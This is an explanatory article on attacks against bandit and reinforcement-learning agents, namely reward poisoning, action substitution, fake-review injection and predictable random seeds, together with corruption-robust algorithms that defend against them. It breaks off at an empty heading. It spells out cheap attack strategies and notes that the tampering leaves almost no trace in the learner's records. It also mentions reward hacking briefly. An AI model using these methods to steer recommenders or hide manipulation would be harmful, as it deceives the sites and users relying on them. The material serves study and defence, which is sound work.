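# Attacks that target a learning agent's exploration and randomness

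## How a learning agent explores, and where an attacker can interfere

A learning agent is a program that improves its choices by acting and observing the results. Websites use such programs to pick headlines and advertisements, shops use them to set prices, and engineers use them to train robots. The agent starts without knowing what its actions lead to, so it has to try them, and it often uses random numbers to decide what to try and when. Attacks on exploration interfere with this process by changing the results the agent sees, predicting or altering its random numbers, or reacting to its experiments. The agent can then form confident but wrong estimates of its options.

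*Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits* (Ma, Jun and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a news website that shows each visitor one article and records a reward of 1 for a click and 0 for no click. The site keeps its rule for picking articles fixed during the day and updates it at night from the day's records. An attacker who breaks into the back end before the update can alter some of the recorded clicks so that the next morning the site shows a chosen article to a chosen audience, such as readers of one political leaning. Ma and colleagues tested the attack on synthetic and real-world data and found that slight changes to the records could be enough to make it work. Their attacker knows the algorithm and can read all the past data, which is more than many real attackers could count on.

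### The bandit problem and regret

The news site faces a multi-armed bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the basic version. An algorithm has K options, called arms, and T rounds. In each round it picks one arm and receives a reward drawn from that arm's probability distribution. The distributions do not change, but the algorithm does not know them, and it sees only the reward of the arm it picked. It therefore has to divide its rounds between exploration, choosing an arm to learn about its rewards, and exploitation, choosing the arm that currently looks best.

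Regret measures how well the algorithm manages this. It is the reward lost by comparison with always having chosen the best single arm. Write μ(a) for the average reward of arm a, M for the highest of these averages, and aₜ for the arm chosen in round t. Then

R(T) = M × T − (μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)).

Suppose readers click headline A 10 per cent of the time and headline B 5 per cent of the time. A site that shows B to 2,000 of its 10,000 visitors has a regret of 2,000 × 0.05, or 100 clicks.

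A no-regret learner still has some regret, but its average regret per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. Slivkins proves that good bandit algorithms keep expected regret to the order of √(K × T × log T), and that no algorithm can guarantee better than the order of √(K × T) on every problem. At that rate, quadrupling the number of rounds only about doubles the total regret.

The guarantee applies to the rewards the algorithm receives. If someone falsifies them so that headline B appears to draw more clicks, a no-regret learner settles on B as reliably as it would have settled on A. The attacks in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) rely on this property, because once the attacker's arm looks best, a competent learner chooses it in almost all the remaining rounds.

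### Two ways of exploring

In each round, epsilon-greedy selection picks an arm at random with a small probability ε, and otherwise picks the arm with the best average so far. The random pick can also land on the leading arm, so with K arms the leader's total probability is 1 − ε + ε/K and every other arm's is ε/K (*Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems*, 2014). Suppose ε is 0.1, headline A has 100 clicks from 1,000 showings, and headline B has 5 clicks from 100 showings. A's average is 0.10 and B's is 0.05, so the site shows A with probability 0.95 and B with probability 0.05. These probabilities would be the same if B's average were 0.099, because they depend only on which arm leads, not on the size of the lead or the amount of data behind it.

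With a constant ε, this site keeps showing B to one visitor in twenty, however clear it becomes that B is worse. It loses about 25 clicks in every 10,000 visits for as long as it runs, so it is not a no-regret learner. The usual remedy is to lower ε over time. *Online Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, gives a schedule under which regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

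A falling ε makes random picks rare. If ε is 10/t in round t (and 1 in the first ten rounds), the algorithm makes about 79 random picks in its first 10,000 rounds and about 7 in the next 10,000. Most of its data on the arms that are not leading comes from those few rounds, so each one can strongly affect its estimates for those arms.

Upper-confidence-bound selection, or UCB, explores where the data are thin. For each arm the algorithm takes the average reward so far, adds an allowance for uncertainty, and picks the arm with the highest sum. In Slivkins's version the allowance is √(2 ln T / n), where n is the number of times the algorithm has tried the arm. Take the same two headlines and a total of 10,000 rounds:

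| Headline | Showings | Average | Allowance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.136 | 0.236 |
| B | 100 | 0.05 | 0.429 | 0.479 |

The site shows B next, although B's average is half of A's, because 100 showings leave a lot of room for error. Each further showing of B shrinks its allowance. If B's average stays at 0.05, the site switches back to A once it has shown B about 534 times. UCB is a no-regret learner, and it needs no schedule for ε.

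### Why the learner depends on exploration

The site can't learn from a click on headline A whether the same reader would have clicked headline B. A bandit learner sees only the result of the arm it picks. If it always picks arm 1, Slivkins asks, "how would it know if arm 2 is better?" Some other learners also get counterfactual evidence, which is evidence about what would have happened under a different choice. An investor who buys one stock can look up the price of every other stock that evening, and a shop that sells a song at one price can infer that the customer would also have paid less.

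Underrating an arm is a more serious mistake than overrating it, because the agent stops picking an underrated arm and never receives the rewards that would correct the estimate. If it overrates an arm, it keeps picking that arm until disappointing rewards bring the estimate down. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) describes how a purely greedy algorithm, which tries each arm once and then always picks the leader, can abandon the best arm after one bad trial, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. With the two headlines above, the site never shows A again if the first reader of A does not click and the first reader of B does, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5 per cent.

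An attacker can produce the same bad luck on purpose. In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) show that once an arm looks bad enough, the learner's exploration rule stops the learner from testing it. For UCB, they prove that the arm is likely to go unused for a period that grows exponentially with the number of records the learner has for it.

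It is harder to make epsilon-greedy selection stop exploring, because it keeps making random picks whatever the averages are. Jun and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker cannot influence which arm it picks at random, so the attacker has to falsify the results of those picks instead.

### From bandits to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning covers the many problems in which an action changes the agent's next situation. For example, a robot that turns left is then in a different place, with different options. Showing a headline to one visitor, by contrast, does not change how the next visitor responds. At each step, the agent observes a state and selects an action using its policy (a rule for choosing an action in each situation), and the environment returns a reward and a new state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats the ordinary bandit as the special case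 in which the state never changes.

The agent tries to maximise the sum of its rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, so with γ = 0.99 a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86. Many methods estimate this future total for every combination of state and action and favour the action with the highest estimate. They often keep past observations, actions and rewards in a replay buffer and learn from it repeatedly.

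Exploration is harder here than in a bandit, because the agent has to reach a state before it can learn anything about it. An attacker who makes the first step down a corridor look bad can keep the agent from learning about anything at the other end. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, notes that an attack may need many steps to take effect, which makes its consequences harder to assess.

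### Seeds, generators and temperature

Computers usually take their random numbers from a pseudorandom number generator, a deterministic program whose output looks random. In *One RNG to Rule Them All*, Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026) point out that the generator's starting value, the seed, is enough to compute the entire sequence, and that security-sensitive software should keep the seed secret, draw it from a large range and renew it often. Temperature controls how random a choice is. The agent picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(estimated reward / τ), where τ is the temperature. When τ is near zero, the agent almost always takes the option with the highest estimate, and when τ is high, it chooses almost evenly. In Murphy's comparison, with τ = 1, two actions with estimates of 4.9 and 5.1 get probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55, while estimates of 1 and 9 give practically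 0 and 1. Epsilon-greedy selection with ε = 0.1 gives 0.05 and 0.95 in both cases. Language models use the same formula to choose the next word from a set of scored candidates.

An epsilon-greedy site draws a random number for each visitor to decide whether to experiment. Someone who knows the generator and the seed can work out in advance which visitors will be part of an experiment. Keeping the seed secret does not protect UCB, which draws no random numbers (except perhaps to break ties), so anyone with a copy of its records can calculate its next choice.

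### Where an attacker can interfere

The loop of choosing, acting, observing and updating has five points at which an attacker can affect what the agent learns from its experiments.

- The reward can change on its way to the learner. Jun and colleagues place their attacker between the world and the algorithm, where the attacker sees the chosen arm and the true reward and passes on a different figure. They argue that large commercial systems leave room for this, because separate components choose the arm, collect the reward and update the policy. In a clinical trial, the same interference could steer most patients towards one treatment or lead researchers to the wrong conclusion about whether it works. The sum of the changes is the attack cost, which can be surprisingly small.

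- The action carried out may differ from the action chosen. The learner then credits a reward to something it did not do. Wu and colleagues warn that in robotics and navigation small deviations can add up to a failure of the whole system. They also describe work by Luo and colleagues, whose attack on actions forces a learner towards a policy of the attacker's choosing, with an attack cost that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The proof requires the learner's own regret to grow slowly too, so here again competence is part of what the attacker relies on.

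- Stored data offer a way in between updates, as on the news site. The attacker need not touch genuine records. Zeng and colleagues consider fake accounts and click fraud, which add false records with plausible values, including records on arms that the learner has never picked. A fake record affects UCB twice over: it moves the arm's average, and it shrinks the allowance for uncertainty because the count goes up. Falsifying an existing reward moves only the average.

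- The source of random numbers decides when an epsilon-greedy learner experiments and on what. Prabhu and colleagues distinguish attackers who exploit existing weaknesses, such as a badly chosen seed, from attackers who tamper with a software library that the system depends on.

- The environment can respond to being explored. Suppose a shop tests a lower price, and a rival matches every test within the hour. The shop sees no gain in customers and concludes that low prices do not work. Every sales figure in its records is correct. The false conclusion comes from treating the rival's reaction to a test as a fixed fact about low prices.

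### Noise, misleading inputs and badly written rewards

Ordinary noise also gives a learner wrong estimates. A headline with a true click rate of 10 per cent may well get 14 clicks from its first 100 showings. These chance errors fall on both sides of the true value and shrink as records accumulate, which is why the UCB allowance falls as n rises. In Slivkins's analysis, after any given number of trials, the chance that an arm's average misses the true value by more than the allowance is at most 2/T⁴. An attacker, however, can push all the errors in the same direction and vary the changes according to which arm the learner picked. More data then makes the problem worse, because the allowance shrinks around a false value.

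Much of the security literature on reinforcement learning deals with misleading inputs, such as an altered camera image that makes a trained driving agent misread the road. Wu and colleagues find that most attacks target what the agent perceives, and that fewer target rewards or actions. They cite experiments in which small changes to the observed state cut the accuracy of well-trained agents by as much as 40 to 60 per cent. Misleading a trained agent this way doesn't change its policy, so it behaves normally again when its inputs return to normal. An attack on learning changes the policy itself, so the error remains after the attacker has gone, and may be permanent if the learner has stopped testing the relevant option.

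Reward hacking needs no attacker. Murphy describes it as the result of a badly specified reward, which the agent maximises without doing what the user wanted, and gives the well-known example of an agent that turns the whole world into a paper clip factory because nobody told it not to. In the same way, an agent that chooses headlines for a news site and is rewarded for clicks may learn to prefer lurid ones. If the clicks come from real readers, the site needs a better reward. But if a rival's fake accounts supply them, the site needs to protect its data better, since even a perfectly written reward would not keep the fake clicks out. The agent cannot tell from the click rate alone which problem it has.

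## Changing the rewards a bandit algorithm sees

An attacker can control a bandit learner without touching its code or its random numbers by changing the rewards before the learner sees them. In the model of Jun and colleagues, the attacker wants the learner to pick a target arm that is not the best one. As the number of rounds grows, the share of rounds in which the learner picks any other arm should shrink to zero, and so should the average size of the changes per round. Neither the attacker nor the learner knows the arms' true average rewards at the start. Jun and colleagues prove that such attacks exist against UCB and against epsilon-greedy selection with a falling ε, and that the total size of the changes need grow only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

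### Why lowering the other arms is cheap

The argument is easiest to follow with an idealised attacker who knows the true averages. In the news site example, readers click headline A 10 per cent of the time and headline B 5 per cent of the time, and the attacker wants the site to show B. Whenever the site shows A, the attacker subtracts 0.06 from the reward, so a click counts as 0.94 and no click as −0.06. The attacker leaves the rewards for B unchanged.

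A's average is now 0.04, so the learner has an ordinary bandit problem in which B is the best arm. Each pick of A adds 0.01 to the learner's regret, measured on the altered rewards. If that regret is at most C × log T, the learner can pick A at most 100 × C × log T times. The attacker changes the reward only in those rounds, by 0.06 each time, so the total change also grows with log T.

The attacker therefore benefits from the learner's efficiency, because once the learner stops choosing the arm that looks worse, the attacker no longer has to change any rewards. A site that explored with a constant ε of 0.1 would keep showing A to one visitor in twenty, and the attacker would have to change rewards by a total of about 30 units in every 10,000 visits for as long as the site ran.

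The attacker could instead leave A's rewards alone and add 0.06 to the reward of B, the target, each time the site shows it. But if the attack succeeds, the site shows B almost every time, so the attacker has to change the reward in almost every round, and the total amount added grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

A real attacker does not know the arms' average rewards. It could guess a fixed amount to subtract from every other arm's rewards, but Jun and colleagues prove that this works only if the amount exceeds the largest gap in average reward between any arm and the target, since otherwise some other arm still looks best. A guess that is too high changes the rewards more than necessary. Their attack instead estimates the gaps from the true rewards, which only the attacker sees. The total change it makes to the rewards is close to the idealised attacker's, with an extra amount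 that depends on how noisy the rewards are.

### The bound for upper-confidence-bound learners

For UCB, Jun and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the learner picks arms other than the target at most

(K − 1) × (2 + 9 × (σ²/Δ₀²) × ln T)

times in T rounds. Here K is the number of arms, σ is the noise in the rewards (roughly their standard deviation), and Δ₀ is a safety margin that the attacker chooses. The attacker keeps every other arm's average below the target's by at least this margin, after allowing for errors in its estimate of the target.

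With two arms, noise of 0.1, a margin of 0.1 and 100,000 rounds, ln T is about 11.5 and the bound is 2 + 9 × 11.5, or about 106. The table gives the results for this case and for a run a hundred times as long, assuming in both that the other arm is really better by 0.1. The attack costs come from a second bound in the same theorem, and both bounds hold together with at least 95 per cent probability.

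| | 100,000 rounds | 10,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Picks of the better arm, at most | 106 | 147 |
| Attack cost, at most | 43 | 56 |
| Learner's true loss, at least | about 9,990 | about 1,000,000 |
| Cost of raising the target by 0.2 instead | about 20,000 | about 2,000,000 |

In the shorter run, the learner loses more than 200 units for every unit of tampering, but its own records show almost no regret. It picked the arm that looks best in 99.9 per cent of the rounds and tried an arm that looks worse about a hundred times, for an apparent loss of a few tens of units at most. A learner that had really found the best arm would have much the same records.

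In simulations the attacks did better than the bound. Over 10 million rounds with two arms, the UCB learner picked the better arm only twice under attack. Without the attack, it picked the inferior target 156 times. The attack doesn't alter the reward from each arm's first trial, so the learner stopped picking the better arm after a single altered reward. An epsilon-greedy learner with ε = 1/t picked the target in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack and in 6 without it. With this ε, the learner makes only about ten random picks in 10,000 rounds, and about half of them land on the target with or without the attack.

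A larger margin requires a bigger change to each altered reward but keeps the learner away from the better arm for longer. If the attacker knows the number of rounds, T, in advance, it can choose the margin so that the total cost grows only as the square root of log T. In the 100,000-round example, a margin of about 0.34 lowers the bound to 11 picks of the better arm and a cost of about 11 units. In *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, Zuo (2020) also gives an attack on UCB whose cost grows at this rate. The paper proves the first lower bound on the cost, which shows that no attack can do much better.

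These attacks depend on knowing which algorithm the learner runs. Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, introduced an attack that doesn't. It estimates the gaps between the arms' mean rewards during the attack, and it succeeds against any learner with logarithmic regret while keeping the total change to the rewards logarithmic in the number of rounds. Because it doesn't use knowledge of the algorithm, it had to change the rewards much more against UCB than the attack that Jun and colleagues had tailored to UCB.

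### Learners built for adversarial rewards

The learners discussed so far assume that each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution, which an attacker violates. Adversarial bandit algorithms drop this assumption and guarantee low regret for any sequence of bounded rewards, even one that an opponent chose in advance to make them fail. The classic example, Exp3, picks arms at random and gradually shifts its probabilities towards those that have done well.

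Ma and Zhou (2023) prove in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* that it does not. They describe results as losses between 0 and 1, where lower is better, and the attacker must keep every altered loss within that range. The attacker does not know which algorithm the learner runs. It knows only an upper bound on how fast the learner's regret grows, T^α, where α is between ½ and 1 (½ for Exp3).

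In the easier case, the target's loss always stays at least a fixed amount ρ below the maximum of 1. The attacker leaves the target's losses unchanged and reports a loss of 1 for every other arm. Each time the learner picks another arm, its loss is at least ρ higher than the target's would have been. The learner's regret guarantee applies to the losses it sees, so its total regret on them is at most M × T^α, where M is a constant that depends on the algorithm. It can therefore pick other arms at most M × T^α/ρ times. Each change is at most 1, so the attacker's total change to the losses is also at most M × T^α/ρ.

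Ma and Zhou point out that when the learner has a better regret rate, their attack is more effective and needs less total change to the rewards. Over a million rounds, T^α is 1,000 when α is ½ and about 31,600 when α is ¾, so the learner with the worse rate could choose arms other than the attacker's target about thirty times as often. They also prove that an attacker who must succeed against every algorithm with regret rate T^α sometimes has to change the rewards by a total of at least order T^α.

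The attack is harder if the target's loss is already at the maximum, because no other arm can then look worse. The attacker must also improve the target a little each time the learner picks it, by an amount that shrinks over time, and the guaranteed cost rises to the order of T^((1+α)/2). Two tests with Exp3 over a million rounds show the difference:

- With losses of 0.5 for the target and 0 for the other arm, the attack raised the target's share of picks from 1.5 to 98.5 per cent, at an average cost of 0.01 per round.

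- With losses of 1 and 0, it raised the share from 0.8 to 92.4 per cent, and the average cost was 0.11 per round. That is cheap only by comparison with the full gap of 1.

Recovering low regret would not necessarily protect such a learner. Suppose two products attract equally many clicks, and the seller of one wants a shop's recommender to show only that one. If the seller succeeds, the recommender loses no clicks, so its regret is zero and its guarantee still holds. Ma and Zhou give a similar example in which the target is slightly worse, but always picking it produces only √T regret. When rewards come from fixed distributions, however, always picking an inferior arm produces regret in proportion to T, so an algorithm that keeps its true regret low under attack cannot be doing what the attacker wants.

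### Changing the action instead of the reward

Liu and Lai (2020), in *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*, consider an attacker who can change which arm the system uses but cannot write false rewards. For example, if the learner picks arm 3 and the attacker substitutes arm 7, the learner credits arm 7's genuine reward to arm 3. They measure the attacker's effort by the number of substitutions.

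An attacker who knew the worst arm would substitute it whenever the learner picked anything but the target. Every other arm would then look as bad as the worst one, and the target would look best. Liu and Lai's attacker has to find the worst arm during the attack, which it can do because it knows which arm produced each reward. Liu and Lai prove that this attacker can make UCB pick the target in all but a logarithmic number of rounds, with a logarithmic number of substitutions. They simulated ten arms with true average rewards from 0.1 to 1.0 over 10 million rounds, and the attack steered the learner to an arm with an average of 0.2.

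The method fails if the target is the worst arm, because no genuine reward can make the other arms look worse than the target on average. Liu and Lai prove that, in this case, no attack with a logarithmic number of substitutions can keep the number of times the learner picks other arms below the order of T^α, for any α less than 9/(64K). With ten arms and 10 million rounds, T^α is less than 1.3, so this protection is weak in practice and the theorem matters mainly as the number of rounds grows without limit. They also propose a version of UCB that tolerates substitutions if it knows an upper limit on their number.

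### Changing stored data

An attacker who can change the records between updates can examine the whole batch and compute the smallest set of changes that puts the target ahead. Liu and Shroff show that for epsilon-greedy selection and UCB, standard optimisation software can solve this problem efficiently, because each arm's average depends linearly on the changes. They expected Thompson sampling to be harder to attack. It draws a plausible average for each arm at random, based on the arm's records so far, and picks the arm with the highest draw, so its choice probabilities have no simple formula. However, they found that a slightly stricter version of the attacker's problem can still be solved.

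Their test used five arms and 1,000 stored rounds. The target's true average was 0, and the others' averages were spread between 0 and 1. All the attacks in 1,000 trials succeeded. The overall size of the changes was below 10 per cent of the size of the original rewards for epsilon-greedy selection, 5 per cent for Thompson sampling and 2 per cent for UCB. The figure for UCB is probably low because UCB always picks the arm with the highest sum of average and allowance. Picking an arm lowers its sum, so the arms' sums stay close together and a small change in rewards can alter their order. Success meant only that the learner would pick the target at its next choice with high probability. That may be enough against a site that keeps its rule fixed until the following night, but a learner that updates after every round would start to collect genuine rewards again.

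*Efficient Adversarial Attacks on High-dimensional Offline Bandits* (Hosseini, Najafi and Soleymani Baghshah, 2026) describes an attack on the reward model that scores a bandit algorithm's stored data. Developers who want to find the best of several image generators can store a set of images from each and let a bandit algorithm decide which generator's images to look at next. A reward model, often one anybody can download, scores each image. The attacker knows the stored images and leaves them unchanged, but alters the reward model's weights before the comparison begins.

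A reward model that takes in many features has many weights, and the attacker can adjust all of them. Each choice the attacker wants to force on the learner adds a condition the new weights must meet. Hosseini and colleagues prove that when there are more weights than conditions, some change to the weights almost always meets every condition. They also prove that the necessary change shrinks roughly as 1/√d, where d is the number of features. Their bound is loose, since it becomes small only when d far exceeds the cube of the number of rounds, but in their simulations the necessary change fell quickly as d rose.

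They also tested the attack on five image generators and two public reward models, one for aesthetic quality and one for how well an image matches its prompt. For about 80 per cent of prompts, the attack succeeded in 90 to 100 per cent of cases. Random changes to the weights had almost no effect, even when they were larger. Shuffling half of the stored data before the comparison made the attack much less successful, because the attacker had fitted the weights to images in a particular order.

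### Who could see and change every reward?

The attacker in Jun and colleagues' model has to watch every round and be able to change any reward before the learner sees it. On a large website, this would be an insider, or an intruder who controls the component that matches rewards to choices or passes them to the learner. Such a person might well have simpler ways to do damage, but few would leave so little sign of trouble in the learner's own records. The proofs also allow changes of any size, which Jun and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. In their simulations, a large change near the beginning made up much of the total change to the rewards, and a site that records only clicks could not record a reward of −0.06, let alone −5.

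Outsiders have less power over the rewards. Ma and Zhou mention a seller who gives out coupons to make a product more attractive. The coupons raise the reward that a recommender sees for that product, which is more expensive than lowering the rewards of other products, but the seller can't make customers enjoy a rival's product less.

Zeng and colleagues point out that nobody can keep overwriting the ratings of thousands of real customers, so a more realistic outsider uses fake accounts. In one version of their attack, the fake records arrive in small batches with pauses in between. The researchers tested the attack on ten films, with rewards based on real ratings and the least popular film as the target. UCB picked that film in 99.68 per cent of a million rounds. When they added the same fake records at random times, the figure was 0.02 per cent. An attacker with fake accounts therefore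 still needs to know a good deal about what the learner has tried.

Zeng and colleagues assume that genuine feedback arrives only for the arm the learner picks. This is false on many review sites, where people also rate restaurants they found on their own. These genuine ratings dilute the fake ones. If they keep arriving at a steady rate, the attacker may have to keep adding fake ratings at a steady rate too, in which case the attack loses its main advantage. Zeng and colleagues also assume that the learner accepts every record without filtering or auditing.

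In practice, sellers often promote their own products instead of disparaging their competitors'. Some Amazon sellers have recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups and refunded their purchases in return for five-star reviews. Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Reward Suppression* when promotion makes sense even for an attacker who wants to use as few fake reviews as possible. Their attacker adds valid records to the stored data before the learner starts and has no access afterwards. If the target's true average is close to the lowest possible rating, the attacker cannot push the other arms' averages clearly below it, so the attacker has to raise the target's average.

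To raise the target's average by ρ, the attacker needs a number of fake records proportional to ρ × T, because genuine ratings will later dilute them. A higher target average also makes the other arms easier to hold down. Each of them needs enough fake low ratings to shrink its UCB allowance below ρ, and that number is proportional to 1/ρ². The total number of fake records is smallest when two thirds of them promote the target and one third lower the other arms. This total grows as T^(2/3) × (K × log T)^(1/3), much faster than the logarithmic totals above. If the target's average is well above the lowest rating, the total falls to the order of K × log T, and nearly all the fake records go to the other arms.

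The paper also tests the attack on film ratings. The target was *Glitter*, which only 11 of 669 viewers had rated highly, and UCB picked it in every round after the attack. But with ten films and a million rounds, the paper's formula requires about 124,000 fake ratings, or one for every seven genuine ones. The learner in this test also began with only five genuine ratings for each film, and the paper doesn't establish how the number of fake ratings needed would change for a site with a longer history.

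## Detecting corrupted rewards and learning despite them

Work on defences usually assumes a limit on the total amount by which the attacker can change the rewards, called the corruption budget C. If each click counts as a reward of 1, erasing 100 clicks uses up a budget of 100. A robust algorithm has a regret bound that grows with C.

Ordinary UCB tolerates very little corruption. Rangi, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2022), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, prove that when rewards must stay between 0 and 1, UCB eventually tries every arm at least log(T/2) times, whatever rewards it receives, which is about 13 times in a million rounds. An attacker whose budget grows more slowly than log T therefore cannot ruin it, but a budget of order log T, as in the attack by Jun and colleagues, is enough to do so.

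### Whether the adversary sees the choice first

An early adversary has to choose its changes to every arm's reward before the learner picks an arm, while a late adversary sees the pick before deciding what to change. Papers often call the early adversary weak and the late one strong.

Suppose the attacker wants the news site to undervalue headline A. An early adversary who subtracts 0.06 from A's reward in each of 10,000 visits uses up 600 units, because the change counts whether or not the site shows A. A late adversary uses up units only on visits when the site shows A.

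The distinction matters only if the learner's choices are random. Xu, Bhuvesh and Abernethy (2021) point out in *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* that an adversary can predict the choices of a deterministic learner such as UCB, so it gains nothing by waiting to see them. They also prove that any no-regret learner that decides only from each arm's average reward and number of trials has some problem on which an early adversary can ruin its performance by altering a share of rounds that shrinks towards zero as T grows. Such learners, which include UCB, epsilon-greedy selection with a falling ε, and Thompson sampling, therefore need special defences even against early adversaries.

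Randomness protects a learner from an early adversary, which alters rewards before the learner picks an arm, but can help a late adversary, which sees the pick first. Exp3 and similar algorithms make up for rarely trying an arm by dividing its reward by the probability of picking it. If that probability is 0.01, altering the reward by 1 shifts the estimate by 100. An early adversary has a 1 per cent chance that the learner picks the arm it altered, so the expected shift is 1. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) explains that a late adversary can save its whole budget for the rare picks.

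### Algorithms for an early adversary

*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) introduced the early adversary and the first algorithms designed to withstand it. The paper starts from a method that tries all arms in turn and drops an arm for good once its average reward is clearly below another's. An attacker who corrupts a few early rounds can make this method drop the best arm.

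If the learner knows C, the maximum total change to the rewards, it can add C/n to its allowance for uncertainty about an arm it has tried n times, because the corruption can move the average of n rewards by at most C/n. With C = 20, the addition is 0.2 after 100 trials and 0.01 after 2,000. The learner takes longer to drop arms, but with high probability it never drops the best one.

This method also explores longer when nobody attacks, so Lykouris and colleagues run two copies of it. The fast copy uses ordinary allowances and handles most rounds. The slow copy runs with probability 1/C in each round. Because an early adversary can't tell which rounds those will be, the slow copy receives only about one unit of corruption on average. When the slow copy drops an arm, the fast copy must drop it too. If C is unknown, the algorithm runs about log T copies, each half as often as the one before,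 so that one of them is slow enough for the actual C.

The regret bound for unknown C multiplies the corruption by the number of arms, K, and divides it by the gaps between them, so corruption raises the bound more when arms are similar. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) reduced this term to the order of K × C. Its algorithm never drops an arm permanently. It works in epochs of increasing length and sets each arm's number of trials according to how far the arm trailed in the previous epoch. It discards older data, so false rewards gradually lose their influence.

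*A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) also removes the factor K. Hu and Chen trace this factor to epoch lengths that depend on the rewards. An attacker who uses the whole corruption budget in one epoch can make the next one longer, so that the learner tries poor arms more often. Hu and Chen fix the lengths in advance and give the spare rounds to the arm that did best in the previous epoch. Other algorithms already kept the extra regret from corruption to order C, but they solve an optimisation problem in every round.

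No algorithm can do much better than a loss proportional to C, the total amount of corruption. Lykouris and colleagues give the example of two arms whose average rewards differ by 1. If the adversary makes them look identical for the first C rounds, the learner can only guess and loses about C/2.

### Algorithms for a late adversary

A late adversary undermines the defences that rely on random picks. For example, once the fast copy has dropped an arm, any further trial of that arm must come from the slow copy, so the adversary knows when to strike. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, return to the method that tries arms in turn with wider allowances, and prove that it also works against a late adversary if the learner knows C. Its regret is at most of the order of

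(the sum of log T / Δ over all inferior arms) + K × C,

where Δ is the gap between an arm's average reward and the best arm's. The sum is the ordinary cost of telling the arms apart. K × C is the cost of the extra trials the learner needs in case the attacker has spent the budget on making a bad arm look good or a good arm look bad.

In the analysis by Wang, Zuo and colleagues, the learner drops an inferior arm at the latest once it has tried each remaining arm

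36 × ln(2KT/δ) / Δ² + 6C/Δ

times, with probability at least 1 − δ. Take the two headlines with click rates of 10 and 5 per cent, a million visitors and δ = 0.05. With C = 0, the site drops headline B after at most about 262,000 showings of each headline, which costs it about 13,100 clicks. To guard against 1,000 altered clicks, it may need another 120,000 showings of each, at a cost of 6,000 more clicks. It pays much of this even if nobody attacks. At a budget of about 2,000, the limit reaches 500,000 showings of each headline, so the site might alternate between them for the entire run and lose 25,000 clicks.

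The factor K is unavoidable here. Suppose one of ten arms gives a reward of 0.1, the others give nothing, and C is 50. A late adversary can change the 0.1 to 0 each time the learner tries the rewarding arm, up to 500 times. The learner therefore has to try an arm more than 500 times before ruling it out. If it tries the rewarding arm last, it will already have lost 9 × 500 × 0.1, or 450. An early adversary would have to use 0.1 of its budget in every round, including those in which the learner tries other arms. It could hide the rewarding arm for only 500 rounds, and the learner would lose at most 50.

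If the learner does not know C, a late adversary can do far more damage. Wang, Zuo and colleagues give an algorithm that works in phases, each twice as long as the last. It assumes a large budget at first and lowers it as the phases get longer. Once the assumed budget is below the true one, the learner may drop the best arm, but it still allows for enough corruption that a fairly good arm will probably survive. The regret is on the order of √(K × T) + K × C². The first term is the regret from ordinary learning when the gaps may be small, and the second comes from settling on an arm that is only fairly good.

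The square reflects the weakness that Ma and Zhou's attack exploits, which is that a budget on the order of a learner's normal regret can be enough to ruin the learner. If that regret is of order √T, a budget of order √T can therefore cause a loss of order T, the square of √T.

The table compares how much regret corruption adds with ten arms, a gap of 0.05 between the best arm and each of the others, and a corruption budget of 100. It leaves out constants and logarithms, so only large differences are meaningful.

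| Algorithm | Adversary | C known? | Cost of corruption | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | early | no | K × C × sum of 1/Δ | 180,000 |
| Gupta and colleagues | early | no | K × C | 1,000 |
| Hu and Chen | early | no | C | 100 |
| Wang, Zuo and colleagues | late | yes | K × C | 1,000 |
| Wang, Zuo and colleagues | late | no | K × C² | 100,000 |

### Options that share features

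A large shop can't try every product separately. In a linear bandit, d features describe each option, and the average reward is a weighted sum of those features, so the learner can use the reward for one product to help estimate the rewards for similar products. One false reward can therefore distort the estimates for many options.

In *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits*, Kim, Lee and Yun (2026) protect a related type of learner without trying to identify false rewards. Their algorithm gives less weight to a reward when the learner has little data on similar options, because such a reward would otherwise move the estimates most. They warn against trusting a figure just because it looks precise. A click rate based on many showings has little random error, but someone may still have falsified it.

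Di and Gu study a late adversary in a harder setting, where even the true rewards need not follow a fixed distribution. They prove a regret bound of order d × √T + d × C, ignoring logarithmic factors, which matches the known lower bounds. In the best earlier result, the first term was √d times as large, which is a factor of ten with 100 features. For general sets of options, the number of actions the new method must consider grows exponentially with d, so it is not yet practical. Both of these algorithms require the value of C in advance.

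Other recent work extends robust learning to ranked lists, in *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025), and to several learners choosing among the same arms, in *Heterogeneous Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits Robust To Adversarial Attacks* (2025). There is little evidence from practice. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025), which presents a way to train learners to adapt under attack, notes that papers on robust algorithms usually include neither a practical implementation nor experiments.

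### Testing whether an arm's rewards have changed

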